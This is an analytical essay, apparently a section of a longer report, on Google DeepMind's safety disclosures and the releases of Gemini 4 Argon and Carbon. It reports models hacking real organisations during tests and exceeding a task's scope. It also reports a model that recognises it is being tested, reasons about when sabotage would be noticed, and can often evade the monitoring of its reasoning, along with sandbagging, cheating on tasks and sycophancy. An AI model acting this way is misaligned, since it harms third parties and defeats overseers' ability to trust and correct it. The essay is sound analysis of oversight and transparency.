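Anthropic handled a similar accident very differently. OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had hacked another company prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations, the earliest in April. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Irregular had also helped run those tests, and that a "misunderstanding" had given the models internet access. Anthropic told Irregular and the affected companies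 on Monday 27 July and published its findings that Thursday.

Anthropic made a public statement three days after its private warnings. Google confirmed the intrusions about seven weeks after learning of them. A developer can have good reasons to wait a while, since the affected companies may need to repair their systems and may not want the publicity. But Anthropic disclosed its incidents without naming the victims.

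It is unclear whether Google's older promises required it to tell the public, because neither the Seoul nor the White House passage on reporting clearly covers an accident during a test. But Google publishes its models' scores on practice challenges, and an intrusion into three real companies is better evidence of a model's abilities than those scores. Even if SB 53 applied here, it would not have required Google to tell the public, because developers report incidents to a state office.

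Hassabis had told Axios on 14 July that the cyber risks of current AI were "warning shots". His own company's model had already produced one, although Google did not yet know it. He proposed a standards body that would test models before release and help fix serious weaknesses found afterwards. He did not say in the essay whether a developer should tell the public when a test goes wrong.

Hassabis was still chief executive when Google learned of the intrusions, and he could have pressed for an announcement in the first week or two. Kavukcuoglu then ran the unit for 44 days before Google confirmed the intrusions. The delay spanned both men's leadership, which suggests that it had more to do with Google's general caution about bad news than with either of them.

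## October to December 2026: Gemini 4's documents and what a change of leader can show

Kavukcuoglu had run Google DeepMind for eight weeks when Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its first flagship model since Hassabis stepped aside. Google documented it far more fully than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. But there is only poor evidence that Kavukcuoglu took public reporting more seriously than Hassabis did.

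### The release of Argon

Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September. By then Google had apparently given up on Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had promised for June, to concentrate on Gemini 4, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. For 13 days, the only people outside Google with access were trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program. Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in a second post, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*.

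Google released Argon in this order because the model can find, confirm and patch serious software flaws without human help. Attackers could use the same skill to break into systems, so giving defenders a head start makes sense. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), Google planned to give the defenders and its own teams a version without cyber guardrails, presumably because a model that refuses to write an attack can't prove that a flaw is real. Argon had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, but Google did not say whether anyone had fixed it. Organisations can take months to patch such software, so a 13-day head start probably helped only a little.

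Google also said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*. This is a clear change from 2025, when Google took 157 days to confirm that any government had received Gemini 2.5 Pro. This time it disclosed its involvement on the day it announced the model, and the government involved was its home government under the Seoul commitments. But Google did not specify in the statement what American officials tested or whether they could have delayed the release.

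### Whether the limited access counts as deployment

The publication delay for Argon was zero days if measured from the first day the public could use the model, and 13 days if measured from 30 September.

The parliamentarians who wrote to Hassabis in 2025 would presumably choose zero. They had argued that a frontier model is deployed once anyone on the internet can use it, and the public could not use Argon before 13 October. Google's rules support the same answer. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reported in July that under the Frontier Safety Framework, access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners counts as a "low-risk" restricted release rather than a public deployment.

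The Fairwind release was less clearly low-risk. The example in Google DeepMind's framework is a release to a small number of trusted testers. Fairwind has 650 partners, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*, though Google described the first users of Argon only as a "set" of defenders. The version without guardrails was also more dangerous than the one the public later received. A dishonest employee at a partner company, or a hacker who broke into one, could have used it for attacks.

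California's SB 53 may be stricter than Google's critics on this point, since it exempts only releases whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google wanted feedback on its safeguards, but it also wanted the defenders to find and fix real flaws, which is ordinary use. If finding and fixing flaws was the main purpose, Google owed a transparency report on 30 September. Google's public list dates the model card 13 October, but it gives only one date for each card. That may be the date of an update, so Google may have published an earlier version.

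The 13-day delay was still a much smaller failing than the 2025 delay, when ordinary users had no safety information about a model they were already using. Vetted partners can ask Google questions directly. But the public had an interest in knowing how Google had judged the risk of sharing an unguarded version, and Google could have told them in a short summary on 30 September.

### What the safety report covers

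Google DeepMind dated the safety report only "October 2026". It probably came out on the 13th, since *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's approach to the model's safety two hours after the launch post.

The report begins with Google's safeguards and then assesses the risks of misuse for weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation. For each, Google DeepMind sets out how someone might do harm, compares the model with the critical capability level and gives outside testing its own subsection. A separate chapter covers tests of whether the safeguards work, including against "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round them. The next chapter covers loss of control, the danger that a model escapes human oversight.

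Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings. Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching three thresholds:

- the critical capability level for cyber attacks
- the critical capability level for weapons, because of what the model could tell someone about biology
- the tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness, at which a model might be able to undermine or evade human oversight

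The word "approaching" makes this hard to interpret. Alert thresholds exist to show that a model is approaching a critical level, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had already passed the one for cyber attacks in spring 2025. Google may have meant that Argon was near the critical levels, or that it might have reached them. Mowshowitz reads it the second way. Google was clearer in August 2025, when it wrote that it could not rule out Gemini 2.5 Deep Think having reached the critical level for weapons.

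Helen King, the unit's vice-president for responsibility, had told Axios in July that if a model reached a critical level without appropriate safeguards, "then we would not be launching". She said no model had reached that level. Google added safeguards to Argon before the wide release, so it kept to her rule. But if Argon did reach a critical level, the public's safety would depend mainly on those safeguards.

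Google DeepMind also added three assessments, covering how far it has automated its own AI research, the overall risk of losing control of its models, and the model's tendencies, such as cheating on tasks. On automation, the company found "no significant end-to-end acceleration", although AI was taking over some parts of the work. Two weeks later, Kavukcuoglu wrote in announcing the next model that Google's researchers and models were "working hand in hand to advance capabilities faster". Both statements can be true if the models speed up only parts of the research, but he was advertising a speed-up that the safety report had played down.

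The company said it published the longer report because models were advancing quickly and managing the risks "requires greater transparency and accountability to the public".

### Mowshowitz's criticisms

Mowshowitz welcomed the report's length and did not find the model alarming, but he called the report "frustrating" because it often concentrated on the wrong details and gave scores he could not interpret. He found the table of thresholds sloppy and confusing. He also found the description of the safeguards vague, and attributed the vagueness to trade secrets. Google's statement in the model card that the results of its adversarial testing "satisfied required launch thresholds" did not reassure him.

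He also accused Google of spin, because it compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. He thought the clearest case was sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar fault, because it gave everyday safety figures only as changes from an older model. Google chose the comparison in both documents, and a 217-page report can mislead readers in this way as easily as a short card.

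Mowshowitz is more concerned that Argon is much better than earlier models at recognising when it is being tested. A model that knows it is in a test may behave better than it would in real use. In one example he quotes, Argon decided against sabotaging a compiler, the program that turns source code into working software, because, according to its written reasoning, it would otherwise become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. It made the right choice, but that reason might not apply when no researchers are watching. Google DeepMind examined this problem, at least for the weapons tests, in a subsection on test awareness and deliberate underperformance. Mowshowitz thinks the evidence is mixed on how much test awareness distorts the results.

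The same ability could weaken Google's monitoring of Argon's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, which Google considers one of its most effective techniques. According to Mowshowitz, the reasoning is readable by default, but Argon can often defeat the monitoring when it has a motive to. Hiding its reasoning makes Argon worse at hard tasks, which offers some protection, because most catastrophic plans would be hard to carry out. Google also avoids training the model directly against its monitors, since that could teach it to hide what it is doing.

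Mowshowitz also worries that every major laboratory is moving towards "holistic" assessments, in which staff run many tests and then make an overall judgement. He thinks this works if a company has a strong safety culture and fails completely if those in charge only want to look safe. So far he has found the decisions of the three main laboratories reasonable, though he complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything". If he is right, looser rules will leave more for the leader to decide, so the leader's convictions will matter more.

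### Gemini 4 Carbon

*Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced another flagship on 28 October, 15 days after Argon's wide release. Cyber defenders again got it first. On 10 November, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the wider release to Google AI Ultra subscribers and paying users of Google's developer service.

The limited period again lasted 13 days. That may be a coincidence, or Google may have settled on a standard period. A standard period would make launches easier to plan but also tempt staff to fit the testing into the time available.

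Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) gives Google's own safety figures. In coding work with Google's teams, alerts about serious behaviour that conflicted with instructions fell by almost 80% compared with Argon. Actions beyond the scope of a task fell by 26%, and Carbon made roughly half as many unsupported claims. Google gave no starting rates for these, so a reader can't tell how often the problems still occur. Google did give rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. On one outside benchmark, such attacks worked on Argon 0.7% of the time and never on Carbon.

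Playtech's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* reports that Carbon got facts wrong more often than Argon did on an independent test of factual knowledge. This finding and the more favorable one could both be true, because the tests measure different things.

Carbon also scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into an attack, compared with 42.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google had strong reason to publish a new assessment, because it had been unable to rule out that Argon was close to the critical level for cyber attacks, and it advertised Carbon as better at cyber security.

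It is unclear whether Google published Carbon's model card on time. Playtech noted on 29 October that Google had not released full technical documentation. A version of Google's list of model cards whose newest entry is from 5 November has no card for Carbon, but the wider release came on 10 November. Google may well have published the card that day, as it did with Argon's on 13 October. Until the card's publication date is known, Carbon is not evidence for or against Kavukcuoglu. Google does not seem to have released another flagship by early December.

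### Argon and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| First public access | 25 March 2025 | 13 October 2026 |
| Limited access before that | None known | 13 days, for cyber defenders |
| Publication delay | 22 days | 0 days |
| First safety document | 6-page model card | 14-page model card, with a 217-page report |
| Results for severe risks | 34 to 45 days after release | Probably the same day |
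| Most serious finding | Passed the alert threshold for cyber attacks | Google could not rule out that it was approaching critical levels for cyber attacks and biological weapons |
| Outside testing | On a preview version from 6 May, by testers Google did not name until August | Separate subsections in the report for weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation |
| Government access | UK AISI, after release | US government, before wide release |

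Argon does better on every row that concerns openness. Some of the gap reflects how little Google initially published in 2025. Even after Google added its technical report that June, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated the detail on biological and chemical risks as moderate for Gemini 2.5 Pro and high for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus.

The comparison also skips the 17 months between the wide release of Argon and Google's first full results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's list now gives exact dates for some of the cards in between, and those for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash match the models' release dates, so Google had them ready at launch. One newsletter's complaint that 3.5 Flash launched without a card is therefore probably wrong. Publishing the card at launch had become normal for the main models more than eight months before Hassabis stepped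 aside.

The documents' contents had also improved under him. Google DeepMind wrote in the Gemini 3 Pro card that the card included more essential information than earlier ones, and it published a separate report on severe risks the same month. The main advances with Argon were a longer risk report and early access for the American government.

### Four explanations of the record

At least four things could plausibly explain why Google's documents were late in 2025 and better afterwards. Hassabis may have lacked authority over launch dates. He may have cared more about preventing harm than about publishing paperwork. Competition may have mattered more than any leader's views. Or new laws and outside pressure may have improved the documents. The table sets out what we would expect to see in each case.

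| Explanation | What we would expect | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis lacked authority | Late documents for as long as he had the same limited powers | March 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro launched without a card. May 2025: Pichai praised fast launches | August 2025: full results at launch for Deep Think. December 2025: Google held back Gemini 3 Deep Think for testing |
| He put prevention before paperwork | Thorough testing before release and little publication | July 2026: his essay proposed compulsory testing but no deadline for model cards | Spring 2025: UK AISI got Gemini 2.5 Pro after release. November 2025: detailed report on Gemini 3 Pro |
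| Competition outweighed any leader | Worse documents as the race got faster, whoever was in charge | February 2025: Brin's memo, then a launch without a card. February 2026: upgraded Deep Think without results | October 2026: 217-page report and a 13-day wait during a rapid series of releases |
| Law and pressure drove improvement | Better documents soon after criticism or new legal duties | April 2025: three cards after press criticism. August 2025: testers' names on the day of the letter | February 2026: no results with the upgraded Deep Think, although SB 53 was in force |

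Hassabis's lack of authority does not explain the improvement in the documents. They got better within months, although he did not visibly gain power in 2025 and Kavukcuoglu's second job that June probably reduced his power. Publishing a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro also need not have delayed the launch, if Google had finished its tests as it claimed. Hassabis's limited powers may still explain why nobody held the model back.

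Someone who favours this explanation could answer that Pichai changed his mind. He boasted in May 2025 of shipping models on any Tuesday, but in October 2026 he promised to release Carbon "gradually + responsibly", according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google’s new AI model*. If Pichai's attitude was decisive, Hassabis did lack authority, but we would still need to know why Pichai changed his mind, and Hassabis may have persuaded him in private.

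The idea that Hassabis put prevention first is the hardest to test, because prevention mostly happens out of sight. It fits what he has asked for in public, and the late results were mostly reassuring. Google's list of model cards has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which, according to a footnote, Google released only as an experimental model. Google therefore seems to have thought that only finished products required a card, and there is no sign that Hassabis objected.

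But outside testing is a form of prevention, and UK AISI got Gemini 2.5 Pro too late for its testing to affect the release. Weeks earlier, Google DeepMind had also weakened the framework's language on pausing, from "would" to "may". A leader who cared more about safety than paperwork should have resisted both. The opposite prediction, that publication would stay poor under him, also failed.

Competition is a good explanation of Google's speed, but a weaker one of the quality of its safety documents. Doshi, Gemini's head of product, agreed in 2025 that frequent releases were part of keeping up with rivals, according to Android Police's *Google Gemini's frenzied AI releases seem to sideline AI safety reports*. Competition was at least as fierce in autumn 2026, when Google announced two flagships within a month and Anthropic released two new models on the day Carbon reached subscribers. If competition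 determined the quality of the documents, they should have got worse.

It may sometimes even encourage caution. Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model in much the same way, and a company loses less by making customers wait if its rivals make theirs wait too.

Law and outside pressure fit the dates best, especially in April 2025. Early that month, Android Police complained that Google still had no card for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had come out months before. Google's list dates the Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite card to 10 April and the 2.0 Flash card to 15 April, and the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card appeared on 16 April. Google had already told Fortune on 2 April that documents were coming, so the criticism may only have sped up their release. The parliamentarians' letter led Google to name the outside testers that August. But the letter cannot have caused the full card for Gemini 2.5 Deep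 Think, which Google published four weeks earlier.

This explanation fits the first half of 2026 less well. SB 53 was already in force, but Google released the upgraded Deep Think without results and did not mention outside evaluators in its main model cards. The law, which carries small penalties, evidently did not by itself determine what Google disclosed.

The EU was due to be able to impose much larger fines from 2 August 2026, and Argon was Google's first flagship after that date. Once staff have written the detailed report that the EU's AI Office requires, publishing a long public version takes fairly little extra work. That is a plausible reason for the 217 pages, but nobody at Google has confirmed it. The White House accord is an unlikely reason. Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* notes that Pichai signed it the day before Google announced Argon.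 Much of the work on the report must already have been under way by then.

All four explanations leave out the danger of the models themselves. Google published its fullest results at launch for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Argon, each of which had passed an alert threshold or raised doubts about a critical level. It wrote much less about Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, which it judged to add little risk. This fits the reason Google gave for expanding the Argon report. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the exception, because it passed the cyber alert threshold but Google was slow to say so.

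### Why August 2026 is a weak test

Comparing Google's documents before and after the handover on 5 August 2026 can't isolate Hassabis's influence, because too much else changed at about the same time. The EU's power to issue fines was due to begin three days earlier, and the American government's access to models before release had become part of how Google launched a flagship. With one company and one fully documented flagship, we can't tell whether an improvement that autumn came from the handover or from either of these other changes.

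Argon was also partly Hassabis's model. Its knowledge cutoff is March 2026, so Google was probably training it well before he left the job. Its developers assessed it under the framework version that Google DeepMind published in April, which introduced the tracked capability levels used in the report. Kavukcuoglu had been taking over the Gemini work for at least a year, and Hassabis remained as chair and could still advise him. The change on 5 August was therefore less abrupt than the new job titles make it seem.

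A better test would compare Google with laboratories that kept the same leader. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety reports grew just as much over the same months, the handover would be an unlikely cause of Google's improvement. Mowshowitz gives a hint of this when he finds in the Argon report "the same story" he sees from OpenAI and Anthropic, with everyday faults becoming rarer and severe risks harder to rule out. But he was describing what the reports found and did not measure how much each company published.

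Google's smaller models offer a rough comparison within the company. In May 2026, under Hassabis, the Gemini 3.5 Flash card relied on the 3.1 Pro card for most of the severe risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the card for a model released that September under Kavukcuoglu, refers readers to the 3.7 Flash card for more on the model's limitations and acceptable uses. These references concern different parts of the cards, but Google was still asking readers to piece together its safety information from several documents.
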